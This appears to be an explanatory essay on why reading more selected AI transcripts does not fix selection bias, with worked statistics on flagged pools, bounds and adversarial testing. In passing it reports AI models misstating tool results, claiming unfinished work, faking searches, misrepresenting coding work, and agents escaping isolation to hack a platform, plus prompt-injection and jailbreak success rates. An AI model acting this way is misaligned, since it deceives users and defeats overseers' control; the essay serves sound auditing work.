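# Why auditing more AI transcripts does not correct selection bias, and which sampling designs do

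## What a transcript audit measures and how transcripts get chosen

In a transcript audit, auditors study how an AI system behaves by reading records of what it did. Each transcript records one interaction: the messages, the system's calls to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and, where the auditor has access, the reasoning the model wrote before answering. A judge, either a person or another AI model, decides whether each transcript shows the behaviour under audit. Companies audit their own products this way, and government institutes and outside researchers do the same with systems they test. Audits nearly always cover only a selection of transcripts, because there are too many to read. The UK AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts from a single set of cybersecurity tests, many of them over 10,000 words long, and a popular chatbot generates far more every day.

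### Turning a question into a quantity

The question "how often does a deployed assistant deceive its users?" has no answer as it stands. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing pipeline built at Microsoft and lists what an auditor must specify before a rate means anything: the behaviour, the unit, the population and the quantity to estimate. The behaviour is hard to define, since "deception" might mean asserting a falsehood, leaving a misleading impression or misrepresenting what the system can do. Even after the auditor settles on a definition, the choice of unit and population can change the rate by a factor of a hundred.

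The failure rate an audit finds depends on the unit it counts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured several kinds of deception in ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI, counting by turn, meaning one reply from the assistant. GPT-5.4 Thinking misstated or invented tool results in about 207 of every 100,000 turns, and claimed to have completed work it had not done in about 259. If every reply carried the same independent 0.207% risk of a misstated or invented tool result, a conversation of ten replies would have a 2% chance of containing at least one, and a user who received 200 replies in a month would have a 34% chance of getting one. Real failures probably cluster, since a broken tool can spoil several replies in a row. Clustering would make the figures per conversation and per user lower, but the per-turn rate alone is not enough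 to work out by how much.

The unit can also change how much better one model looks than another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because the newer model makes more claims per response. Some researchers report two units, as in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), which gives hallucination rates both per conversation and per utterance. For agents that write code or operate a computer, the natural unit is often the task, and one task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

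The unit an auditor samples also affects the measured failure rate. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, so a conversation with fifty user turns had fifty chances of entering the sample. An auditor who draws conversations uniformly and judges only the last reply in each gives that conversation the same weight as one with a single turn. If failures build up late in long conversations, the two procedures will produce different rates from the same log, each correct for the population it samples.

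The target population is the full set of transcripts that the audit is meant to describe. Williams and colleagues define theirs in unusual detail. It covers ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and excludes temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attachment. The GPT-5.4 sample came from two weeks in March 2026. The rate of 207 per 100,000 therefore applies to those conversations, and may or may not hold for a law firm uploading contracts.

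The *ASSERT* case study samples a different population, made up of conversations generated for the audit. Fogliato and colleagues had one AI model play the user in 120 scenarios written to elicit deceptive behaviour from GPT-5.5. The judge marked 82% of the resulting transcripts as compliant, leaving 18% with some form of deception, compared with fractions of a percent for each category in the ChatGPT figures. These rates aren't directly comparable because the models, definitions and judges differ. Even if those were the same, there would be no reason to expect the rates to match, because the conversations come from different populations.

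### Finding failures, estimating rates, comparing models

Auditors read transcripts to discover kinds of failure they did not know about, to estimate how common a known failure is, and to compare models or months. These tasks require quite different samples.

A sample weighted towards likely failures is often better for discovering them, because a single transcript can prove that a failure exists. The UK AI Security Institute began its study by reading failed attempts at ten tasks, and noticed that one model kept refusing to do them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends seeking out runs that hit a limit or an error, runs that barely passed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found an unintended shortcut. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, warns that spot-checking may not catch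 infrequent behaviour such as cheating. OpenAI also considers targeted tests better than samples of ordinary use for risks that are rare but severe.

Random samples do reveal new failures when the failures are common enough. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, had a newer model rewrite the next reply, and ran an automated audit on the results. They report that this method would have caught "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

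Discovery cannot supply a rate, and Dubois and colleagues say explicitly that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence. To get a rate, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had to count instead of read. They used a program to analyse the lengths of all the transcripts, found a cluster of very long ones from the refusing model, and concluded that the model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its 710 attempts. There is no sampling problem when a program can check every transcript like this. Otherwise, an estimate needs a sample that represents the target population, or one drawn with known unequal chances that the auditor can correct for afterwards.

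Comparing models is easier in one respect, because if two models face the same prompts, the difference between them is real for those prompts, however unusual the prompts are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test built from coding tasks that OpenAI picked to elicit dishonesty. On these tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it does not expect the rates to match those in production, and the ratio may not match either.

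Comparing months is harder, because the users and their requests change along with the model. Williams and colleagues found that for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and its successor. They note that OpenAI was updating system prompts during those weeks, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, an auditor who compares one week in March with one in June could easily mistake a change in traffic for an effect of a new model. The comparison needs at least a representative sample from each period, preferably covering several weeks, and the same judge for both.

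### How transcripts reach the auditor

Whatever decides which transcripts an auditor sees is the selection rule. Six are common.

A random draw gives every unit in the log the same chance of selection. It requires access to the whole log, which for a commercial chatbot usually means working at the company that runs it.

With automated flagging, reviewers read transcripts that a detector has marked as suspect. In April 2026 OpenAI was scoring its internal coding agents' transcripts for misalignment from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read those that scored 3 or 4. Detectors can be much cruder. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few but missed those that the models had phrased in other ways.

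User reports supply conversations that somebody complained about. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations that users have flagged as containing errors, and it expects error rates there to be much higher than in production. User reports miss successful deception, because a user who has been deceived doesn't know there is anything to report.

Adversarial prompt selection means choosing prompts because they make a model fail, or because someone expects them to. People write such prompts by hand, attacker models generate them, and companies collect them from real traffic. OpenAI, for example, built its "Challenging Prompts" around production conversations that earlier models had handled badly. A prompt can therefore come from a real user and still belong to a heavily selected set.

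Outsiders get transcripts mainly from users who donate them, since companies usually cannot share private conversations. The best-known donated collection is WildChat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used it as a stand-in for private traffic. Between April 2023 and May 2024, WildChat's creators offered free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to have their conversations released with identifying details removed. Its million conversations therefore come from users who wanted free access and did not mind publication.

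Finally, a company may release transcripts after an incident. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to message one another and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from them in detail, but it covers only the roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the agents' message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. OpenAI also set the range of dates (METR, 2026). The transcripts are strong evidence of what those agents did, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents in general do it.

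A sample can combine more than one selection route, which makes the word "random" ambiguous. Sheahan and Carroll drew roughly 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat, but users donated the conversations in WildChat, so this is not a random sample of everyone who uses ChatGPT.

### Sampling error, and an error that does not shrink

Even a perfect random draw gives a slightly different answer each time, because chance decides which transcripts land in the sample. Statisticians measure the size of this variation with the standard error. For a share p estimated from n independent random draws it is

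√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate. The n sits under a square root, so halving the error takes four times as many transcripts, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Here is how that works out for a true rate of 207 per 100,000, the GPT-5.4 figure for false claims about tools:

| Random turns read | Failures expected | Standard error (per 100,000) | Standard error as a share of the rate |
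|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 144 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 21 | 45 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 207 | 14 | 7% |
| 700,000 | 1,449 | 5 | 3% |

Reading a thousand transcripts provides almost no information about a failure this rare. For rare behaviour, the relative error of the estimated rate depends on how many failures the audit finds, and is close to one divided by the square root of that number.

The same formula shows whether a difference between models could be due to chance. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted severe flags, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to. Astra had 34 (0.063%) and Sol had 73 (0.135%), with standard errors of about 0.011 and 0.016 percentage points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the gap of 0.072 points is nearly four times its standard error, too large to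 attribute to chance. But the formula also assumes independent draws within each run, and Fogliato and colleagues point out that test cases written from one template tend to resemble each other. When they do, the sample holds less information than its size suggests, so the true uncertainty is larger.

When the sample contains no failures, the formula gives an absurd standard error of zero, so the auditor needs a different calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n clean transcripts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n random transcripts with no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This upper bound is 1% for 300 transcripts and 0.1% for 3,000. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic for their WildChat sample of 100,000 conversations, where a failure with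 a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The 3/n bound assumes that the judge would recognise a single failure. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched some 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate they could rule out was about 0.0029%, compared with 0.0004% from the 3/n bound.

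The 3/n bound also assumes that the transcripts are a random sample from the target population. GPT-6 Astra made no attacks on decoy systems that OpenAI had planted in a set of very hard hacking challenges. Applying 3/n to that result would bound the rate of such attacks only on similar challenges, and OpenAI calls the result limited evidence about other tasks.

Reading more transcripts does not correct for how they were chosen. On the Challenging Prompts for harassment, GPT-5.5 produced disallowed content 17.8% of the time. On conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated the figure at 0.056% of turns, using a method the company describes as experimental and sometimes biased. That method would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300 to close the gap. If OpenAI collected a hundred times as many challenging prompts in the same way, the standard error would drop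 to a tenth of its former size, but the estimate would stay near 18%, because a prompt's chance of entering the set depends on whether it makes models fail. Selection bias is the difference between the true rate and the value the estimate converges to, and it does not depend on sample size. Fogliato and colleagues write that more transcripts in their own deception audit make the estimate more precise only for the population the audit generates, and that a claim about real users requires a separate argument connecting the two.

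## Why auditing more flagged transcripts does not correct the estimate

A hypothetical company logs 1,000,000 transcripts in a month. The assistant misbehaves in 1,000 of them, so the true rate is 0.1%, but the company doesn't know this. A detector scans them all and flags 10,790, of which 800 are bad and 9,990 are good. This would be a very good detector, since it catches 80% of the bad transcripts and flags only 1% of the good ones. Auditors then read the flagged transcripts, and we assume for now that they judge every one correctly.

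Of the flagged transcripts, 7.4% are bad, which is 74 times the true rate. Auditors who draw from this pool at random will get estimates centred on 7.4% however many they read:

| Flagged transcripts read | Bad ones expected | Estimate | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7.4% | 2.2% to 12.7% |
| 1,000 | 74 | 7.4% | 5.8% to 9.1% |
| 10,790 | 800 | 7.4% | 6.9% to 7.9% |

The last row has no sampling error because the auditors have read every transcript the detector flagged. They know exactly what share of flagged transcripts are bad, but they still don't know the share among all transcripts.

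### Where the bias comes from

Let Y be 1 for a bad transcript and 0 for a good one, and let π be a transcript's inclusion probability, its chance of reaching an auditor. Write E[·] for an average over all N transcripts in the target population, so the true rate is E[Y]. The auditors can expect to read N·E[π] transcripts. They can expect N·E[πY] of those to be bad, since good transcripts add nothing to that sum. As the audit grows, the share of bad transcripts in it therefore tends to

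E[πY] / E[π]

Subtracting the true rate gives the selection bias:

E[πY] / E[π] − E[Y] = (E[πY] − E[π]·E[Y]) / E[π] = Cov(π, Y) / E[π]

The covariance, Cov(π, Y), is positive when bad transcripts are more likely to be selected than good ones, negative when they are less likely, and zero when both are equally likely on average. The number of transcripts read does not appear in the formula.

In the example, if the auditors read the whole flagged pool, π is 0.8 for a bad transcript and 0.01 for a good one. Then E[π] is 0.01079, E[πY] is 0.0008 and the covariance is about 0.00079, so the bias is 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. If they read only 1,000 of the flagged transcripts, every π is divided by 10.79. The covariance and E[π] are then divided by 10.79 too, so their ratio, which is the bias, stays the same.

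*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) uses the same formula for surveys that anyone can fill in, where π is a person's chance of taking part. Because the average π is in the denominator, a survey that reaches a smaller share of the population can have a larger bias. Bethlehem compares ordinary Dutch government surveys, with response rates around 70%, to an open web survey that about 170,000 people completed, or 1.3% of Dutch adults. In the worst case, the web survey's bias could be 13 times as large, despite its large sample. A flag that passes on 1.1% of transcripts selects a similarly small share, so an estimate based on those transcripts could have a similarly large bias.

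For a yes-or-no outcome, the odds that an audited transcript is bad equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of a bad transcript's chance of selection to a good one's. Here the true odds are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 0.8/0.01 = 80, which gives odds of 80 to 999, or the same 7.4%. Reducing false alarms would make the detector more useful for finding misbehaviour, but it would make the estimate even worse. If engineers cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the pool would hold 800 bad transcripts and 999 good ones, and the audited rate would rise to 44%.

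### A change in the flag looks like a change in the model

Suppose the company loosens its flag the next month, while the model and its users behave exactly as before. The new flag catches 950 of the 1,000 bad transcripts and 49,950 good ones, so 1.9% of flagged transcripts are now bad. Misbehaviour has not changed, but someone comparing the percentages in the two monthly reports would conclude that it fell by three quarters, and someone comparing the counts of bad transcripts would conclude that it rose 19%, from 800 to 950.

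The audited rate can also move in the opposite direction from the true rate. If the number of bad transcripts had doubled to 2,000 in the second month, the looser flag would have caught 1,900 of them along with 49,900 good ones. The audited rate would have halved to 3.7% while the true rate doubled.

If the original flag were unchanged, the same deterioration would raise the audited rate from 7.4% to 13.8%. Flagged data can therefore track a trend, as long as the flag keeps catching the same share of bad transcripts and the same share of good ones. But those shares can change even if the detector doesn't. A new model may misbehave in ways the detector wasn't designed for, or a news story may prompt users to report more.

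Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2020, when countries kept changing whom they tested for COVID-19. In *Robust estimates of the true (population) infection rate for COVID-19*, Phipps, Grafton and Kompas (2020) estimated the true number of infections in 15 developed countries because confirmed cases could not be compared directly between countries or over time. They found that detection had generally improved during the pandemic, so part of any rise in confirmed cases came from better detection.

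### Meng's identity

The bias formula describes what happens on average over repeated audits. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a version for the single sample an auditor actually has:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the target population that the auditors read, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a true rate p. ρ is the correlation, over all N transcripts, between the outcome and a selection indicator that is 1 for transcripts the auditors read and 0 for the rest. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

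The identity follows from the bias formula when the 0-or-1 selection indicator replaces the probability π. The indicator has mean f and standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the expression above. Because this derivation uses only algebra, the identity holds for any sample, however it was selected, provided the recorded outcomes are correct.

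For the full flagged pool, f is 0.01079, √((1 − f)/f) is 9.57 and σ is 0.0316. The error is 0.073, so ρ must be about 0.24. That is a high correlation for an outcome this rare. By a formula in Meng's paper, the maximum here is 0.30, which would require the 10,790 flagged transcripts to include all 1,000 bad ones. Simple random samples from a million transcripts typically have a ρ of about 0.001.

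The middle factor gets smaller as f rises, which seems to suggest that reading more flagged transcripts should help after all. It doesn't, because ρ rises to match. These are the values for audits whose estimate lands on 7.4%:

| Flagged transcripts read | ρ | √((1 − f)/f) | σ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 | 100 | 0.0316 | 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 31.6 | 0.0316 | 7.3 points |
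| 10,790 | 0.242 | 9.6 | 0.0316 | 7.3 points |

The error starts to fall only when the auditors run out of flagged transcripts and begin on the unflagged ones.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of simple random draws that would give the same mean squared error. It is approximately

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

By this measure, the full flagged pool of 10,790 transcripts is equivalent to 0.19 random draws. An audit of one random transcript gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, with a root-mean-square error of 3.2 points, compared with 7.3 points for the flagged pool. Nobody should audit only one transcript, because it would almost certainly be good and the auditor would report a rate of zero. But zero is only 0.1 points from the true rate, so even an auditor who guessed zero without reading any transcripts would be closer than one who used the flagged pool's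 rate of 7.4%.

The loss is smaller, though still large, when the behaviour is more common and the selection is weaker. Suppose another behaviour has a true rate of 5%, and a transcript showing it is only 1.2 times as likely to be flagged as one that doesn't. The audited rate will be 5.9%, and reading all 10,790 flagged transcripts will give an estimate about as accurate as reading 540 random ones. Meng shows that even a dataset covering half of a population gives an estimate no more accurate than 400 random draws would if the average correlation is 0.05.

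Auditors should check which effective sample size they are using. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual one, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, measures the precision lost to unequal weighting and leaves out selection bias. Equal weights cause no such loss, so Kish's figure for the flagged pool would be the full 10,790.

*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) defends a large COVID-19 survey against criticism based on Meng's ρ, objecting that ρ applies only to estimating a single figure for a whole population. The objection is fair, because a flagged pool with a ρ far from zero can still reveal new kinds of failure, and can show a trend if the flag selects transcripts the same way over time. But the rate at which a model misbehaves is a single figure for a whole population, so ρ still applies to estimating it.

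### Why the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value

The standard error does not include the difference between the true rate and the average result of repeated audits. As the sample size n grows, the confidence interval narrows around that average, 7.4%, and the probability that it contains the true rate, 0.1%, approaches zero.

If auditors read 100 flagged transcripts, about one audit in eight will find four or fewer bad ones, and an interval extending two standard errors either side of the estimate will then include the true rate. With 1,000 transcripts this practically never happens. The true rate is 2.8 standard errors away from the expected estimate at 100 transcripts, 8.8 at 1,000 and 29 at 10,790. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same growth for election polls, where the error measured in standard errors rises with √n if the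 sampled fraction and ρ stay fixed. A company with ten times the traffic and the same flag would be 92 standard errors off. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

This makes advice on sample size easy to misuse. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests planning for about 200 transcripts to estimate how common a violation is, which keeps the margin of error under five percentage points when the rate is 10% or less. That is sensible for a random sample. An auditor who read 200 flagged transcripts from the example would get a margin of error of 3.7 points, but the estimate would be wrong by 7.3 points.

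In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated the effect with real chatbot ratings. They used PRISM, a dataset in which users scored all 68,371 responses from 1 to 100 and picked the ones they preferred. Because every response had a score, the researchers could compare any estimate with the true average. Users gave the responses they picked 81.7 on average, and the rest 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which picked responses appeared about half as often as rejected ones, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average well under 95% of the time.

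The selection in that experiment was mild compared with a detector's. When the sample was 5% of the responses, the correlation had a magnitude of about 0.03. By Meng's identity, this correlation puts the estimate of the overall average off by an eighth of a standard deviation, which is more than seven standard errors for a random sample of the same size.

### What flagged transcripts do establish

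Econometricians distinguish statistical imprecision, which decreases as the sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain with an infinite sample (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*). The bad transcripts that the flag missed are an identification problem. If the flag had missed 20,000 bad transcripts instead of 200, the true rate would be 2.08% instead of 0.1%. The auditors would still have the same 10,790 transcripts, including the same 800 bad ones, so rereading them could not show which rate was true.

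Manski's approach is to work out what the data imply without any assumption about the missing part. Split the true rate into two pieces:

true rate = (rate among flagged × share flagged) + (rate among unflagged × share unflagged)

Flagged transcripts contribute 7.4% × 1.079%, or 0.08%, to the true rate. The other 98.9% of transcripts are unflagged, and the rate among them could be anything from 0 to 100%. So the true rate lies between 0.08% and 99.0%.

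The lower bound is useful and requires no theory of how the flag works. It is the 800 bad transcripts divided by the million in the log, or 0.08%. Reading more flagged transcripts improves only this bound. Auditors who had read only 1,000 of them would estimate that bad transcripts in the flagged pool make up between 0.06% and 0.10% of the log, and reading the rest would give the exact figure.

Even the lower bound can be too high, because some flagged transcripts may not belong to the target population. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of trajectories, and that many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. Anyone using those alerts to set a lower bound on the rate in ordinary work would first have to exclude the tests.

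The upper bound is nearly useless on its own. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who in 1954 helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers, later decided that the results were too large to be useful. Manski replies to such complaints that reporting a wide bound is honest. Researchers can narrow the bound by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

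COVID-19 testing is a good model for doing this with flags, because early in the pandemic doctors mostly tested people who already seemed ill. NBER's *What Can We Learn about COVID-19 Infection Rates and Infection Fatality Rates* describes how Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari bounded infection rates in Illinois, New York and Italy using the share of people tested and the share of tests that came back positive. They also assumed, among other things, that infection was more common among the people tested than among everyone else. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) goes further and measures how strongly testing favoured the infected with a factor κ, which is an infected person's odds of being tested divided by an uninfected person's odds.

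For transcripts, κ is the odds that the detector flags a bad transcript divided by the odds that it flags a good one. If the judge makes no mistakes, Stoye's formula gives these bounds for the example:

| Assumption about the flag | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 99.0% |
| Flags bad transcripts at least as readily as good ones (κ ≥ 1) | 0.08% | 7.4% |
| κ ≥ 10 | 0.08% | 0.87% |
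| κ ≥ 100 | 0.08% | 0.16% |

Under the weakest assumption, the audited rate of 7.4% is an upper bound on the true rate, and it is much more useful as a bound than as an estimate. The assumption seems safe for a deployed detector but less safe for user reports, which miss successful deception.

The stronger assumptions happen to be true in the example, since κ is 396, but the auditors can't work that out from the flagged transcripts. To calculate κ, they would need to know how many bad transcripts the flag missed, and if they knew that, they would already have the true rate. Evidence about the missed transcripts has to come from outside the flagged pool. The simplest source is a random sample of unflagged transcripts, which stratified sampling uses to correct the estimate.

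### Selection also distorts comparisons

Auditors often want to know what correlates with misbehaviour, such as whether long conversations go wrong more often than short ones. Using a flagged pool to answer this, even if its overall rate is off, assumes that the bias affects both groups alike.

Suppose half of the million conversations are long and half are short, and that length makes no difference to misbehaviour, so each half has 500 bad transcripts. The flag catches 80% of the bad ones at either length. Long conversations, however, contain more text that might set off a false alarm, so the flag picks up 1.8% of the good long ones and only 0.2% of the good short ones. The totals are the same as before:

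| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| True rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Bad transcripts flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Good transcripts flagged | 8,991 | 999 |
| Rate among flagged | 4.3% | 28.6% |

In the flagged pool, short conversations look nearly seven times as likely to be bad. This is because good short conversations rarely set off the flag, so a short one that is flagged has a fair chance of being bad. An engineer who trusted this comparison might look for a nonexistent problem with short conversations.

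If the flag had worked the same way at both lengths, the audited rate would have been 7.4% for each, and the comparison would have been right although both rates were wrong. Comparisons can stay correct under selection, but only if the flag favours bad transcripts over good ones to the same degree in every group. The log records the length of every conversation, so the auditors can partly correct the problem by dividing the number of bad transcripts they found at each length by all 500,000 conversations of that length. This gives 0.08% for both and removes the false association, but only because the flag catches the same share of bad transcripts at both lengths. If it missed more of the long ones, long conversations would look safer than they are.

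Uneven attention from human reviewers can also bias the estimate. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes ways to monitor AI systems whose outputs experts can override, warns that experts check high-stakes cases more carefully. They may therefore override the AI more often in those cases, even if its outputs are no worse. The paper proposes analysing each risk level separately, which makes sense as long as scrutiny is fairly even within each level.

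*Machine Learning for Analyzing Non-Countermeasure Factors Affecting Early Spread of COVID-19* examined which features of a country were associated with its infection rate. Many associations were statistically significant across all countries but disappeared when the analysis included only countries that had done enough testing. Poorer countries had tested little and therefore found few infections, which could make anything associated with poverty look protective.

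### When selection does no harm

Selection causes no bias when it is unrelated to the outcome. For example, reading every transcript whose serial number ends in 7 should be fine. A rule that favours some kinds of transcript over others is also fine if every group recorded in the log has some chance of selection and, within each group, bad and good transcripts have the same chance.

For example, suppose 100,000 of the million transcripts are about coding and contain 500 of the bad ones, a rate of 0.5%, while the other 900,000 contain the remaining 500, a rate of 0.056%. Auditors who are worried about coding read 5,000 random transcripts from each group. Coding makes up half of their sample but only a tenth of the log, so the raw rate is about 0.28%. Because they know the size of each group, they can weight the two rates by 0.1 and 0.9, which brings the estimate back to 0.1%.

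Statisticians call the first condition "missing at random". *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) shows that the bounds narrow to a single value under this assumption, which explains why the assumption is popular. Manski thinks it is rarely credible for observational data.

Weighting without that condition can make the estimate worse. In the earlier example of long and short conversations, the auditors know that half of all conversations are short, but short ones make up only 13% of the flagged pool. If they correct for this in the usual way, by giving the two audited rates equal weight, the estimate rises from 7.4% to 16.4%, even further from the true 0.1%. The correction fixes the mix of lengths, but at either length, bad transcripts are still more likely to be flagged than good ones.

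The second condition fails when part of the target population can never enter the sample. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) gives an example from web security. Estimates from random samples of Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, converged quickly as the samples grew, but even with large samples they were about 30% lower than estimates from the much broader Common Crawl archive. Websites that aren't on the list can't be selected, so weighting the sample can't correct for their absence.

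An automated detector that flags every transcript scoring above a threshold almost certainly can't meet both conditions. If the auditors group transcripts by score, the first condition holds trivially, because the flag selects everything in the high-scoring groups and nothing in the others. But the second condition fails, because transcripts in the low-scoring groups have no chance of selection. If the auditors group by something else, such as topic or length, each group may contain some flagged transcripts, but these are still the ones with high scores, which are more likely to be bad if the detector works. Both conditions can hold only if the score adds no information about misbehaviour beyond what the topic or length already provides, and there would be no reason to deploy such a detector.

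User complaints are less mechanical, and the right records could in principle explain which transcripts receive them. The PRISM experiment suggests this would be hard in practice. Selection in that experiment depended only on whether the user had picked the response, so weighting by that variable would have removed the bias. An auditor of complaints has no such variable and would need a substitute, perhaps an AI judge's score. When Kawano and colleagues had an AI judge predict the users' ratings, its scores for picked and rejected responses differed by about 5 points, while the users' own ratings differed by about 28. Grouping transcripts by a score like that would remove little of the bias.

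They also considered a more sophisticated method, prediction-powered inference, in which an AI judge scores every transcript and human labels on a sample correct the judge's average error. This also fails if it doesn't account for how the sample was selected, because the judge's errors on the selected transcripts differ from its errors on the rest.

Selection is most likely to be harmless when a flag built for one behaviour is reused to study another. A filter for violent content might flag transcripts almost independently of arithmetic mistakes, so ρ for those mistakes could be close to zero. Meng stresses that data quality depends on the question, so a pool that is unusable for estimating one rate may be fine for estimating another. But otherwise unrelated behaviours can share a cause. If long conversations trigger the violence filter more often and also contain more arithmetic, the flagged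 pool will overstate the rate of arithmetic mistakes unless the auditors adjust for length.

In all these cases, the flagged transcripts cannot show whether the assumption holds, because they contain no direct information about how flagged and unflagged transcripts differ. The auditors can test the assumption only by reading some of the unflagged transcripts.

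## What failures found by adversarial prompts can and cannot show

In adversarial prompt selection, a tester searches for requests that make the model fail, sends them and reads the replies. This creates new conversations, whereas flagging selects from those users have already had. The resulting failure rate is an average over the test prompts, and real use may contain few or no prompts like them.

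Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x, P(x) the share of x in real use, and Q(x) its share of the test. Then

true rate = Σ P(x) f(x)

test rate = Σ Q(x) f(x)

The two sums use the same model and differ only in their weights. Running more test prompts brings the estimate closer to the second sum, which may be close to the first or far from it.

Failures found by adversarial prompts are also weaker evidence about the failure rate than flagged failures are. The 800 bad transcripts in the hypothetical company's flagged pool were failures in real use, so they set a lower bound on the true rate. Finding 800 prompts that cause failures in testing sets no such bound, because users may never send any of them.

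### Kinds of use the test never draws

Suppose a test consists entirely of single questions, while 30% of real use is long conversations. Even if the tester asks every possible single question and the model never fails, the true failure rate could be anything from 0 to 30%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues more generally that all the failures could be on inputs that the test almost never samples but users send constantly. A test that finds no failures therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use without some further assumption linking the two.

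VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results from testing Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. More attempts in the coding environment would not have revealed this vulnerability.

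Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public chat dataset to measure how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. On a score based on shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A second score, from a neural network that represents meaning, gave nearly the same figures.

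Lists of harmful requests unsurprisingly differ from ordinary traffic, and part of the gap probably arises because prompts in any narrow set resemble each other more than they resemble prompts in a broad set. The scores also don't show how wrong a failure rate is, since two prompts with similar wording can have very different chances of failure. Kaur adds that the real queries represent only ordinary users. The benchmarks might be close to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

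### Attack success depends on effort

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A failure with a probability of 0.1% per try has a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 10 tries, 9.5% in 100 tries and 63% in 1,000 tries. The same attack on the same model can therefore have a reported success rate of 0.1% or 63%, depending on whether the rate is for single tries or sets of 1,000.

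Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. When the model answered each request once, their AI judge flagged no answers as harmful. When it answered each request 100 times, the judge flagged at least one answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave 42%. These figures measure the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful, so a request with one harmful answer counts the same as a request with 99.

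Some testers count a request as broken only if every try succeeds, which is how *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures an attack's reliability. If each try independently has a 50% chance of success, a request tried ten times has a 99.9% chance of counting as broken when one success is enough, but a 0.1% chance when all ten tries must succeed.

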